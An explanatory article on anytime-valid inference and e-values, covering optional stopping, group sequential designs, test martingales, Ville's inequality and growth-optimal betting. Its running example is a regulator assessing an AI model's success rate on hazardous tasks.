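# Anytime-valid inference and e-values: statistical evidence that survives optional stopping and continuation

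## Why does stopping when the results look good spoil an ordinary test?

Anytime-valid inference is a family of statistical methods whose error guarantees hold no matter when data collection ends, even if researchers stop because they like the results. It belongs to sequential analysis, the study of data as they arrive, which Wald, Anscombe, Robbins and others launched in the 1940s and 1950s. It stayed a small niche until about 2017, when interest surged, according to Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. Much of the newer work uses e-values, a measure of evidence that can replace the p-value. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, say the name is roughly five years old and the underlying idea is most of a century old.

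Anytime-valid methods address a defect in ordinary significance tests, which keep their advertised error rate only if investigators set the amount of data before seeing any results. Medical researchers ran into this problem in clinical trials, and internet companies in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page on live users. AI regulators would face it too wherever a developer tests its own model and can stop, extend or repeat the testing at will.

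### A test with a fixed number of attempts

Suppose a regulator treats an AI model as dangerous if it succeeds in at least 20% of attempts at a set of hazardous tasks. To get clearance, the developer must supply evidence that the model's success rate is below 20%. The attempts are independent, and each has the same unknown probability of success.

The null hypothesis is the claim that a test is designed to refute, in this example that the success rate is 20% or more. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, which here means clearing a dangerous model. The regulator accepts at most a 5% probability of that error. This maximum is the level of the test, usually written alpha.

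Suppose the developer commits to 50 attempts and the model succeeds in 5. If the true success rate were exactly 20%, we would expect 10 successes, and the chance of 5 or fewer would be 4.8%. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable to the developer as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. (We use exactly 20% because a higher true rate would make so few successes even less likely.) Since 4.8% is below 5%, the regulator clears the model. Six successes would give a p-value of 10.3%, so with 50 attempts the regulator clears the model only if it succeeds five times or fewer.

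Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null hypothesis. Under this rule, a model passes 96% of the time if its true rate is 5%, but only 62% of the time if its true rate is 10%. A model with a 10% rate is safe by the regulator's definition, yet it fails nearly four times in ten, so an honest developer has a good reason to want more data after a disappointing result.

A confidence interval expresses the same calculation as a range. The procedure for a 95% interval produces ranges that contain the true value in at least 95% of repetitions. For 5 successes in 50 attempts, the one-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of about 19.9%, just under the line. This is a fixed-sample interval, so its 95% guarantee, like the p-value, depends on the number of attempts having been set at 50 beforehand.

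### What a second look adds

Now suppose the model succeeds six times or more in the first 50 attempts, and the developer runs another 50 and tests all 100 together. A 5% test fixed at 100 attempts clears the model if it succeeds 13 times or fewer, with an error probability of 4.7%. Each test alone keeps the error probability below 5%, but a model with a true rate of exactly 20% now has two chances to be cleared. It has a 4.8% chance of passing at 50 attempts and a further 2.9% chance of failing at 50 and passing at 100, for a total of 7.7%. This is less than the sum of the two error rates because both tests use the first 50 attempts. It is still more than 5%, and the second test can't correct a false clearance at the first because the developer has already stopped.

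A developer who looks after every attempt gains many more such routes. Fourteen failures in a row already give a p-value below 5%, and a model at exactly 20% produces that run 4.4% of the time. Almost the whole allowance has gone before attempt 15. The later opportunities come at the points where the 5% rule first tolerates one more success:

| Attempts so far | Successes at which the 5% rule clears | Cumulative chance of clearing a model at exactly 20% |
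|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% |
| 22 | 1 | 7.0% |
| 30 | 2 | 8.6% |
| 37 | 3 | 9.8% |
| 44 | 4 | 10.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 11.8% |

A single test at 50 attempts would have had an error rate of 4.8%. Borderline models are the most likely to be wrongly cleared, but repeated testing increases that risk by a larger factor for models further below the threshold. For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, testing after every attempt raises the chance of clearance by attempt 50 from 0.07% to 1.1%.

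In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied the probability of getting a significant result within the first 50 tests, including for binomial data (successes and failures, as in the running example). Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated the binomial case for a fair coin, with a 5% test after every toss, and found a false-alarm rate of about 17% by 50 tosses, 23% by 100 and 26% by 150. These figures are higher than those in the table partly because the coin test is two-sided, so it counts false alarms in both directions.

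The usual reference figures for equally spaced looks come from a table in Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. With normally distributed data and a two-sided 5% test, the overall error is 14% after 5 looks, 19% after 10, 25% after 20, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. The increase slows because neighbouring looks share most of their data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a similar figure from a simulation, 37.6% after 100 uncorrected looks at an imaginary school experiment.

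The chance of a false clearance never stops growing, though. Suppose a model's true rate is exactly 20% and its developer looks at the results after 100 attempts, 10,000, a million and so on. At each look, 99% of the data are new, so the outcome is nearly independent of earlier ones and carries close to a 5% chance of a false clearance. The chance of getting through *k* such looks without one is roughly 0.95 to the power *k*, which shrinks to zero. A developer who keeps looking forever will therefore clear the model with probability one. (A model at 25% is different, because its observed rate settles above 20% and clearance eventually becomes practically impossible.) A limited number of looks also inflates the error. In simulations of web experiments, *Always Valid Inference* (2015) found more than twice the nominal error at 10,000 observations, a common size for such tests, even under the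 milder of the stopping policies it tried.

In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated 50,000 trials of a useless drug, with a 30% response rate in both arms. Each trial had up to 200 patients per arm and up to 20 looks, one after every ten patients per arm. The test was one-sided, with a nominal error rate of 2.5%. Stopping at the first p-value below 2.5% gave a false positive in 14.8% of trials. Pocock's 25% counts false positives in both directions, so the comparable one-sided figure is half that, 12.5%. The small excess probably comes from using a large-sample formula on as few as ten patients per arm.

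Switching to a Bayesian criterion hardly helped. A rule that stopped once the posterior probability (the probability that the drug is better, given the data and a prior assumption) passed 97.5% was wrong in 13.5% of trials. Both uncorrected rules look excellent to their users because, when the simulated drug worked, they detected it 93% of the time, after an average of about 75 patients per arm.

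The stopping rule matters to a regulator mainly because it affects how often dangerous models get through. An old and respectable view holds that it has no bearing on a separate question, how to interpret the data. *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* (2020) quotes the classic statement of this view, from Edwards and colleagues in 1963: "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation". On this view, five successes in 50 attempts mean the same thing whatever the developer was planning to do next. Ramdas and colleagues agree in part, since planned peeking does not affect Bayesian inference from a prior that expresses somebody's actual beliefs beforehand. They add that the problem returns with the default priors people tend to use in practice.

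### Stopping, continuing and leaving things out

Optional stopping means looking at the results so far to decide when to end data collection. Researchers can do it in good faith. Ramdas and colleagues cite the lead author of a well-known experiment on "power posing" (the supposed benefits of adopting confident postures), who later disavowed the finding. Her team ran about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way, and at the time "it seemed like saving money". In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

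Optional continuation means deciding, after seeing one study's result, whether to run another and combine the two. The second study may be unplanned, and a different team may run it on different tasks. If the developer pools the attempts and tests again, the calculation is the same as for the two looks at 50 and 100 attempts, and the error is again 7.7%. Medicine has this problem in its literature reviews as well as its trials. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, complain that many systematic reviews are updated repeatedly without any adjustment.

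Selective reporting is a different problem from optional stopping because some of the data never reach the analysis. Suppose the developer runs ten assessments of 50 attempts each on a model whose true rate is exactly 20%, and submits only the most favourable one. There is a 39% chance that at least one assessment passes, and the submission looks to the regulator like an ordinary fixed-sample test.

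People confuse these behaviours partly because the word "peeking" covers more than one of them. *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* defines it as reporting only progressively more extreme values as the sample grows. Someone who does this picks the most flattering moment in a complete record, and a statistic that is valid at all moments at once can account for that. Methods that tolerate optional stopping and continuation do not solve the problem of hidden runs, because no statistic can make up for attempts that are missing from the record.

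### Planned looks

Counting the looks afterwards and correcting for that number does not keep the error rate at 5%, because the number of looks depends on the data. A developer who passes at the first look will count one look and claim the full 5% for it, while one who fails will look again at a stricter level. The first look alone therefore carries a 5% chance of a false pass, and every later look adds to it. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) defends something close to this correction, arguing that a researcher who planned five tests but made only three should correct for three. In its view, an error rate belongs to the inference somebody actually reports, so unexecuted plans are irrelevant. That may be enough for a reader weighing a single article, but it does not help a regulator who has to answer for all clearances taken together.

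To address this problem, medicine adopted group sequential designs, which fix the looks in advance and make each test stricter. Pocock's version uses the same reduced significance level at every look, chosen to keep the overall error rate at 5%. The level is 1.58% per look for 5 looks, 1.06% for 10 and 0.75% for 20. He illustrated the method with data from a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as though there had been five planned looks. At the last look, the difference in tumour response had a p-value below 5% but above 1.58%, so it was not significant under this design, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

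O'Brien and Fleming proposed a very strict threshold at early looks and a looser one later. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* states both rules in terms of the *z*-score, the observed effect divided by its standard error. With *K* equally spaced looks, Pocock stops when *z* exceeds a constant, while O'Brien and Fleming stop at look *k* when *z* exceeds a different constant divided by the square root of *k/K*. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, a protocol for a trial in intensive care, planned three analyses at significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%, where Pocock's table gives 2.21% for each. The final test stays close to an ordinary 5% test, and the two extra looks raised the number of patients needed only from 546 to 560.

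Both designs fix the number of looks. Lan and DeMets relaxed this requirement in 1983 with the spending function, which specifies how much of the 5% a study may have used by the time any given fraction of the planned data has arrived. In the running example, a function might allow 1% by the halfway point and the other 4% by the end. The dates of the looks can then change, since each boundary follows from the allowance released so far, but the function and the planned total must stay fixed. Under these conditions, the guarantee holds. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation, an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary calibrated for the 20 looks had an error rate of exactly the intended 2.5%.

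Somebody then has to enforce the plan. The developer would have to lodge it before the first attempt, stating the number of looks or the spending function, and the maximum number of attempts. The supervisor would need to know about every look that could have led to a stop. In Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had analysed interim results, yet 22 of the 38 with an answer about stopping rules had none, which suggests that good intentions are not enough without supervision. Pocock also wanted interim results kept within a small committee, perhaps a statistician and a clinician who took no part in the trial, because investigators who see them begin to behave differently.

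Drug regulators can insist on such arrangements. The draft guideline on adaptive trials from ICH, the body through which drug regulators and industry agree common standards, covers only "prospectively planned" modifications, and *Development of the ICH E20 Guideline on Adaptive Designs in Clinical Trials* (Bretz, Rantell and Koch) lists trials with unplanned changes as out of scope. An AI developer holds the model and the test equipment, and can run another fifty attempts in an afternoon. Unless the regulator can observe the testing, it must rely on the developer's word for the number of looks. If the last planned look ends without clearance, the schedule has used up its whole 5% error allowance, leaving none for a rerun.

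## What is an e-value, and why does it survive any stopping rule?

Group sequential designs work only if the developer keeps to the plan, but e-values need no plan for stopping. The tester bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true, and measures the evidence against it by the money won. If the null is true, a developer can't expect to come out ahead by choosing when to end an assessment, just as a gambler facing fair odds can't by choosing when to leave the table.

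### One bet

Ramdas and Wang describe the bet as a contract between two parties, Forecaster and Skeptic. Forecaster maintains that the null hypothesis is true. Skeptic doubts it, pays one dollar and later receives *E* dollars, an amount that depends on the data through a formula Skeptic chose before seeing them. *E* is never negative, so Skeptic can lose the dollar but no more. Forecaster should accept the contract if the average payout under the null hypothesis is at most one dollar. Any payout that meets this condition is an e-value:

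*E* ≥ 0, and 𝔼[*E*] ≤ 1 if the null hypothesis is true,

where 𝔼 stands for the expected value, the average over many repetitions. In the running example the null hypothesis covers every success rate from 20% upwards, and the condition has to hold at each of them.

The fixed test on 50 attempts fits this definition. It works like a ticket that costs 1 and pays 20 if the model succeeds five times or fewer, and nothing otherwise. If the true success rate is 20%, the ticket pays out 4.8% of the time, so its average payout is 0.96. At higher rates the average is lower. Any test at level alpha can take this form, with a payout of 1/alpha when the test rejects. The drawback is that such a ticket usually pays nothing, which leaves its holder with no money to keep betting.

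A statistic that averages at most 1 and never goes below zero can't often be large. Suppose an e-value reached 20 more than 5% of the time. Those occasions alone would push its average above 20 × 5% = 1, which contradicts the definition. This is Markov's inequality, and for a general level alpha it reads

P(*E* ≥ 1/alpha) ≤ alpha.

To prove it, let *I* equal 1 when *E* is at least 1/alpha, and 0 otherwise. Then *I* ≤ alpha × *E*, because alpha × *E* is at least 1 when *I* is 1 and is never negative. Taking expected values gives P(*E* ≥ 1/alpha) = 𝔼[*I*] ≤ alpha × 𝔼[*E*] ≤ alpha. A regulator who clears a model only when the e-value is at least 20 therefore keeps the type I error rate at or below 5%.

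### A bet on every attempt

Markov's inequality covers a single number checked once. To allow for stopping at any moment, we need a bet that continues throughout the testing. The gambler starts with 1 and, before each attempt, stakes half of their current wealth on the model failing. If the true success rate were 20%, failure would be four times as likely as success, so fair odds would give a winning bet a profit of a quarter of the stake. Each failure therefore multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.125, while each success loses the stake and multiplies their wealth by 0.5.

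The same multipliers come from comparing two hypotheses. Suppose the gambler suspects that the true rate is 10%. A failure has probability 0.9 under that suspicion and 0.8 at the threshold, and 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. A success has probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The gambler's wealth is thus a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. After *S* successes and *F* failures it equals

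*M* = 0.5^*S* × 1.125^*F*.

A likelihood ratio is a fair bet against the hypothesis in its denominator. If *p* gives the probabilities under the null hypothesis and *q* those under the alternative, the expected payout under the null is the sum of *p* × (*q*/*p*) over all outcomes. The *p*s cancel, leaving the sum of *q*, which is 1. In the example, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Ramdas and colleagues point out that when the null is a single distribution, the converse also holds: every bet whose payout averages exactly 1 under the null is a likelihood ratio for some alternative, because multiplying the payout by *p* gives a probability distribution.

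At a true success rate *r*, the expected multiplier per attempt is 1.125 − 0.625*r*. This multiplier is exactly 1 at a rate of 20%, 0.97 at 25% and 0.94 at 30%. It exceeds 1 only if the rate is below 20%, in which case the null hypothesis is false.

A test martingale is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1, never goes into debt and plays a game that is fair under the null hypothesis. Writing *M*(*t*) for wealth after *t* attempts, the conditions are

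*M*(0) = 1, *M*(*t*) ≥ 0, and 𝔼[*M*(*t*) | everything known after *t* − 1 attempts] = *M*(*t* − 1).

A test supermartingale allows the game to be unfavourable as well as fair, so the final "=" becomes "≤". In the running example, the gambler's wealth is a test martingale if the true rate is exactly 20%, and a test supermartingale for the null hypothesis as a whole, since higher rates make the game worse for the gambler. The attempts need not be independent. A dangerous model's chance of success may vary from one attempt to the next, provided that it is never below 20% given everything that has happened so far.

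The technical term for "everything known" is the filtration, the record of information available at each moment. The gambler may use this record to vary the stake but must place each bet before seeing the attempt it concerns, a rule that *What are these new e-things?* (Vukcevic, 2026) summarizes as "Declare your bet before you play."

The regulator can clear a model at the 5% level once wealth reaches 20. If the model fails every attempt, wealth passes 20 at attempt 26, when it reaches 21.4. Suppose instead that the model succeeds at attempts 12 and 25 and fails at the rest. Wealth grows to 3.7 by attempt 11, and the first success cuts it to 1.8. It recovers to 7.5 by attempt 24, and the second success cuts it to 3.8. It then grows to 19.5 by attempt 39 and 22 at attempt 40, when the regulator can clear the model. Each success cancels the gains from almost six failures.

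### Leaving the table

A stopping time is a rule that determines at each moment, from the record so far, whether to stop. "Stop after 50 attempts" is a stopping time, and so are "stop at the third success" and "stop as soon as wealth reaches 20". "Stop just before the next success" is not, because following it would require knowledge of the future. According to the optional stopping theorem, if *M* is a test supermartingale, then

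𝔼[*M*(τ)] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ.

The wealth at the moment of stopping is therefore an e-value, whichever stopping rule the gambler follows.

For example, a developer whose model succeeds exactly 20% of the time might stop if the first attempt fails and run one more if it succeeds. The developer has an 80% chance of stopping after the first attempt with wealth of 1.125. In the other 20% of cases, wealth falls to 0.5 and then moves to 0.5625 or 0.25, for an average of 0.5. The overall average is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, because the losses in those 20% of cases exactly cancel the small gain that stopping early makes likely.

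The general proof treats stopping as a way of betting, because a gambler who leaves at τ has the same money afterwards as one who stays and stakes nothing. The stopped wealth is therefore still a test supermartingale, and its expected value at any fixed time *n* is at most 1. If the stopping rule has a deadline, setting *n* to that deadline shows that the expected value of *M*(τ) is at most 1. Without a deadline, the stopped wealth approaches *M*(τ) as *n* grows without limit. Since the wealth is never negative, the expected value of this limit can't exceed the limit of the expected values (Fatou's lemma), so it is also at most 1.

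The theorem needs no restriction on the stopping rule because a test martingale's wealth must stay at zero or above. It would fail if the gambler could borrow without limit. Vukcevic traces the word "martingale" to gambling strategies in eighteenth-century France, the best known of which is to double the stake after every loss. On a fair coin, a gambler who does this is certain to win eventually and end up exactly one unit ahead, but there is no limit to how much they may have to borrow first.

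Grünwald's lecture slides, *Many Problems with P-values*, give a shorter argument for likelihood ratios. The expected likelihood ratio at stopping is the sum of *p* × (*q*/*p*) over every sequence of outcomes at which a given rule would stop, which again reduces to the sum of *q*. That sum is the probability of ever stopping if the alternative is true, so it is at most 1. The guarantee therefore holds, in the slides' words, "even if we do not know for what reason we stopped".

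An ordinary p-value lacks this property, as an example from Ramdas and Wang shows. A scientist wants to know whether a coin favours heads and receives the results of eight tosses, all heads except the third. The p-value is 3.5% if the person who collected the data planned eight tosses, and 7.8% if they planned to continue until they got five heads in a row. The scientist can't tell which figure applies without knowing the plan. A bet on a 75% chance of heads yields an e-value of 8.5 under either plan, as long as the record includes every toss from the start. A regulator who receives a test record from a developer is in the same position as the scientist.

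### The whole path

Optional stopping concerns wealth at one moment, however chosen. The regulator wants to know the chance that wealth reaches 20 at any moment at all, because a developer can test until it does. Ville's inequality supplies the answer. If *M* is a test supermartingale, then under the null hypothesis

P(*M*(*t*) ≥ 1/alpha for some *t*) ≤ alpha.

To prove this, let τ be the first time that wealth reaches 1/alpha, with τ infinite if it never does. This is a stopping time, so *M*(τ) is an e-value by the optional stopping theorem. If wealth reaches 1/alpha, *M*(τ) is at least that large, and by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most alpha. Vukcevic describes this bound for gamblers as a "one in a million chance of becoming a millionaire". Stopping at the first crossing is the strategy most likely to produce a false clearance, and even this succeeds at most 5%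 of the time when alpha is 5%.

A dangerous model therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being cleared, no matter how long its developer keeps testing. For each number of successes, the table shows the earliest point at which wealth can reach 20 and the cumulative risk for a model exactly at the threshold.

| Attempts so far | Successes | Wealth | Cumulative chance of clearing a model at exactly 20% |
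|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0 | 21.4 | 0.3% |
| 33 | 1 | 21.7 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 2 | 22.0 | 1.1% |
| 47 | 3 | 22.3 | 1.5% |
| 53 | 4 | 20.1 | 2.0% |
| 60 | 5 | 20.3 | 2.3% |

By attempt 50 the risk is 1.5%, compared with 11.8% for an ordinary test after every attempt. The gap then widens, because the risk from ordinary tests keeps rising towards 100% while the betting test's risk levels off between 4.4% and 5%. This range follows from the average of 1. At a true rate of 20%, gamblers who never reach 20 end up with almost nothing, so those who do reach it must account for the whole average. Each of them holds between 20 and 22.5 on reaching it, because the last step is always a failure, which multiplies an amount below 20 by 1.125. They therefore make up between 1/22.5 and 1/20 of all gamblers.

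The gap below 5% comes from this overshoot, the amount by which wealth passes the target. Ramdas and colleagues say overshoot is the main reason Ville's inequality is loose when data arrive one at a time, but they consider the effect minor in practice.

Models further above the threshold are much less likely to be cleared. At a true rate of 30%, wealth raised to the power of about 2.6 is a fair game, because its expected multiplier is 1. Wealth reaches 20 exactly when this power of it reaches about 2,400, so by Ville's inequality the chance of clearance is at most about 1 in 2,400, or 0.04%. The same calculation for a rate of 25% gives a bound of 0.4%.

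A developer who keeps testing also becomes less likely to reach clearance as bad results accumulate. Suppose a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% has succeeded in 20 of its first 100 attempts, as we would expect. Its developer's wealth is then about 0.012. (The average over all such developers is still 1, because a few lucky ones hold very large sums.) Ramdas and Wang give a version of Ville's inequality that starts from the current wealth and bounds the chance of ever reaching 20 at that wealth divided by 20. For this developer, the chance is at most 0.06%. The 5% limit describes the risk before testing begins, so a developer with a dangerous model who has been lucky enough to reach 10 may have up to a 50% chance of clearance from there.

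### Many games at once

A single bet against a 20% rate also works against all higher rates. But a bet is allowed only if it is fair or unfavourable under every distribution in the null hypothesis, and for some null hypotheses no such bet can make money. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of exchangeability, the hypothesis that every ordering of the data is equally likely. If the gambler sees every observation as it arrives, the only bets allowed against exchangeability leave wealth constant or shrinking.

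One solution is to play many games in parallel, each against a different distribution in the null hypothesis, and to count only the wealth in the worst game. That minimum is an e-process. The general definition is a sequence of non-negative statistics *E*(1), *E*(2), … such that

𝔼[*E*(τ)] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ, if the null hypothesis is true.

Ramdas and colleagues use an equivalent definition, in which each distribution in the null hypothesis has a test martingale that is always at or above the e-process. Ville's inequality holds for the e-process too, since the e-process can't reach 20 unless that martingale has reached 20 by then.

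Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but an e-process need not be a supermartingale. In the running example, let one gambler bet on a 10% rate against 20%, another against 30%, and so on up to 100%, and take the poorest gambler's wealth as the e-process. If the first attempt succeeds, the poorest is the one betting against 100%, with 0.1/1 = 0.1. If the second attempt fails, that gambler becomes infinitely rich, because a failure is impossible at a 100% rate. The poorest is now the one betting against 50%, with 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. If the second attempt succeeds instead, the minimum falls to 0.01. At a true rate of 20%, the minimum after a first success therefore rises on average from 0.1 to 0.29 on the second attempt, which can't happen with a supermartingale. The minimum is still a valid measure of evidence because it never exceeds the wealth of the gambler betting against the true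 rate. There is no reason to use it in the running example, since the single bet against 20% always does at least as well.

### Current evidence and best evidence so far

Wealth can fall after it reaches 20. If the model cleared at attempt 40 with wealth of 22 had continued and succeeded twice more, its wealth would have dropped to 5.5. The error guarantee would still cover the clearance, because the 5% in Ville's inequality already counts every path that ever reaches 20, including those that later fall back. A regulator might reasonably dislike this, since the evidence at attempt 42 is much weaker than it was two attempts earlier. The regulator is free to withdraw the clearance, since doing so cannot increase the number of dangerous models cleared.

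The always-valid p-value expresses the same idea on a familiar scale. It is 1 divided by the highest wealth so far:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / max(*M*(0), *M*(1), …, *M*(*t*)).

The anytime-valid p-value starts at 1 and never rises. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that it ever drops to 5% or below is at most 5%, which is another form of Ville's inequality. In the example, it reaches 4.6% at attempt 40 and stays there after the two extra successes.

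The highest wealth reached is not an e-value. At a true rate of 20%, the maximum after one attempt is 1.125 if the attempt fails and stays at the starting amount of 1 if it succeeds. Its average is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1 for an e-value. A developer who quotes the highest wealth as the evidence is claiming money that has since been lost. The e-value has to be the wealth at the time of stopping, which is also the figure a follow-up study can build on. Ramdas and colleagues mention formulas that shrink the maximum enough to make it a valid e-value. Ramdas and Wang think the always-valid p-value tends to exaggerate the evidence, and compare it to judging companies by the greatest wealth they ever had.

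The reciprocal of an ordinary p-value calls for similar caution. Five successes in 50 attempts gave a p-value of 4.8%, whose reciprocal is about 21, but the gambler's wealth on the same record is only 6.3. Ramdas and Wang explain such gaps by treating the p-value as a bet chosen in hindsight. Suppose Skeptic could choose from a range of one-dollar tickets, each paying 1/*r* dollars if the p-value turns out to be *r* or less. Each ticket is fair on its own, but taking the reciprocal of the p-value amounts to claiming the payout of the best ticket after seeing the result, which would be worth more than one dollar. On this record, the fixed test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level and the betting test does not, partly because the betting test must remain valid whenever the gambler stops.

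### From Ville to the revival of 2019

Jean Ville introduced test martingales in his 1939 thesis to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of probability; he had no interest in testing scientific hypotheses. He called his inequality the theorem of gamblers' ruin. A gambler who starts with one unit and tries to win the casino's entire capital is unlikely to succeed.

Abraham Wald applied the same kind of process to statistics in 1945 with the sequential probability ratio test. The test computes the likelihood ratio after every observation, rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio is high enough and accepts it if the ratio is low enough. Limits of 20 and 0.05 are sufficient for 5% error rates in both directions. In the running example, five successes in a row would take the ratio to 0.03 and end the assessment without clearance.

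Ramdas and Wang show how many tosses such a test can save by simulating a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. A fixed-sample test with 5% error rates needs 280 tosses, while Wald's test stopped after an average of about 138 tosses when the coin was fair and 139 when it was biased. The fixed test rejects fairness at 154 heads, where the likelihood ratio is only 0.96, so it can reject on data that fit a fair coin slightly better than the biased one. The threshold can be this low because the data are tested only once, after all 280 tosses.

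Vukcevic shows how to make Wald's test anytime-valid by removing the lower limit and rejecting the null hypothesis when the ratio reaches 1/alpha. The result is a "test of power one", which never accepts the null hypothesis and, if the alternative is true, is certain to reject it eventually. In the running example, a model with a 10% success rate would therefore get its clearance if testing continued long enough. For Wald's test, however, textbooks often recommend an upper limit slightly below 1/alpha, such as 19 instead of 20 for 5% error rates. If a developer uses 19 but ignores the lower limit and carries on, Ville's inequality guarantees only that the chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. An upper limit of 20 keeps the 5% guarantee even if the developer ignores the lower limit.

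In the late 1960s, Herbert Robbins, Donald Darling and their colleagues developed tests of power one, along with confidence sequences, which apply the same principle to estimates. Wald had designed a particular stopping rule, but Robbins wanted guarantees that would hold whenever the investigator stopped, which is also the aim of the modern work.

Grünwald's slides date the revival to four papers that appeared in 2019. Glenn Shafer's *Testing by Betting* argued for reporting scientific evidence as winnings. *Safe Testing*, by Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen, argued for using e-values to combine a growing series of studies. Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang showed how to merge e-values and convert them to and from p-values. *Universal Inference*, by Larry Wasserman, Aaditya Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan, gave a general method for testing null hypotheses that contain many distributions.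 Ramdas and Wang also include work from 2018 and 2020 in the revival. By their account, researchers had been using different names for the same object until five of them settled on "e-value" in a 2020 video call. They later discovered that the name was already used for two other measures, one of sequence matches in bioinformatics and one of hidden bias in epidemiology.

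## How are the bets chosen so that evidence grows?

The 5% limit on false clearances holds for any bet that is fair or unfavourable under the null hypothesis, even a poorly chosen one. The choice of bet affects whether and how soon a safe model is cleared. The running example has so far used one bet, which stakes half the gambler's wealth on failure at every attempt and suits a model with a 10% success rate.

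### Why gamblers maximise the logarithm

Choosing the bet with the highest expected payout can lead to bankruptcy. If the true rate is 10%, staking half multiplies wealth by 1.0625 on average, while staking everything multiplies it by 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125. But a gambler who always stakes everything goes bankrupt at the model's first success, and further testing cannot help after that. Their wealth reaches 20 only if the first 14 attempts all fail, which happens 23% of the time. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2024), in *Safe Testing*, reject expected payout as a target for this reason, and compare the outcome to losing all one's money in the first round of roulette.

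A statistician can choose the bet that maximizes the expected logarithm of the payout. Each payout multiplies the wealth, so the logarithm of wealth is a sum. Over many independent attempts, the average term in that sum approaches its expected value, called the growth rate, *g*. After *t* attempts wealth is roughly e^(*gt*), so a bet with a higher growth rate eventually overtakes any bet with a lower one. Ramdas and colleagues trace the principle to Kelly in 1956 and Breiman in 1961, and gamblers know it as Kelly betting. Grünwald and colleagues call the e-value with the highest growth rate under a given alternative "growth-rate optimal", and use growth where an ordinary test would use power.

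If the true rate is 10% and the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth on failure, the growth rate is

*g* = 0.9 × log(1 + *f*/4) + 0.1 × log(1 − *f*),

with natural logarithms. This is highest at *f* = 1/2, the stake in the running example. The result is no accident, because the likelihood ratio *q*/*p* is always the best bet when the null hypothesis is a single distribution *p* and the data really follow *q*. Any rival bet that is exactly fair has the form *s*/*p* for some other distribution *s*. The expected advantage of *q*/*p* over its rival is the average of log(*q*/*s*) under *q*. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or relative entropy, is never negative. The highest possible growth rate is the same divergence calculated between *q* and *p*.

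Ramdas and Wang show that the expected logarithm is the only way to rank bets that meets two modest requirements. The ranking should not depend on how much money the gambler already holds. And if repeating one bet endlessly is sure to reach any target, the same must be true of every bet ranked at least as high. They also show that the criterion can mislead, by constructing an e-value that exceeds 100 more than 99% of the time when the alternative is true, yet has an expected logarithm of minus infinity because its rare bad outcomes are so extreme. The running example avoids this problem as long as the gambler never stakes everything.

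### How many attempts clearance takes

At a true success rate *r*, the bet on 10% has a growth rate of

*g*(*r*) = *r* × log 0.5 + (1 − *r*) × log 1.125 = 0.118 − 0.811*r*.

Each attempt adds *g* to the logarithm of wealth on average. If *g* is positive and the developer stops on reaching 1/alpha, the expected logarithm at that moment is therefore *g* times the expected number of attempts (Wald's identity). We know that the logarithm is then log(1/alpha), apart from a small overshoot, so

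average number of attempts ≈ log(1/alpha) / *g*.

At alpha = 5%, log wealth must reach log 20, which is 3.00. For a model at 10%, the growth rate is 0.037, so reaching this threshold takes about 82 attempts on average, or up to 85 with the overshoot. Individual assessments vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 60 attempts. Ramdas (2025), in *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)*, notes that Kelly betting also minimises the expected time to reach a wealth target, at least when the target is large.

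The table gives the growth rate for three bets, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

| True success rate | Bet on 5% | Bet on 10% | Bet on 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.094 (32) | 0.077 (39) | 0.043 (69) |
| 10% | 0.016 (187) | 0.037 (82) | 0.026 (116) |
| 15% | −0.062 | −0.004 | 0.008 (358) |

An overconfident bet delays the result more than an overcautious one here. For a model at 10%, the overcautious bet on 15% adds about 34 attempts to the average, while the overconfident bet on 5% adds more than 100.

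A model with a true rate of 15% is below the danger line, but the bet on 10% has a slightly negative growth rate against it, because growth is negative whenever the true rate is above 14.5%. Ramdas and Wang prove that when growth is negative, the chance that wealth exceeds any given target at attempt *t* shrinks to zero as *t* increases. A lucky run may still bring wealth to 20 first, and the regulator would then clear the model. This happens within 100 attempts about 23% of the time, so most assessments of ordinary length would end without clearance. With unlimited testing, the figure rises to about 75%, because the growth rate is only just below zero. Under the bet on 5%, the same model has less than a 25% chance of clearance, however long the developer continues.

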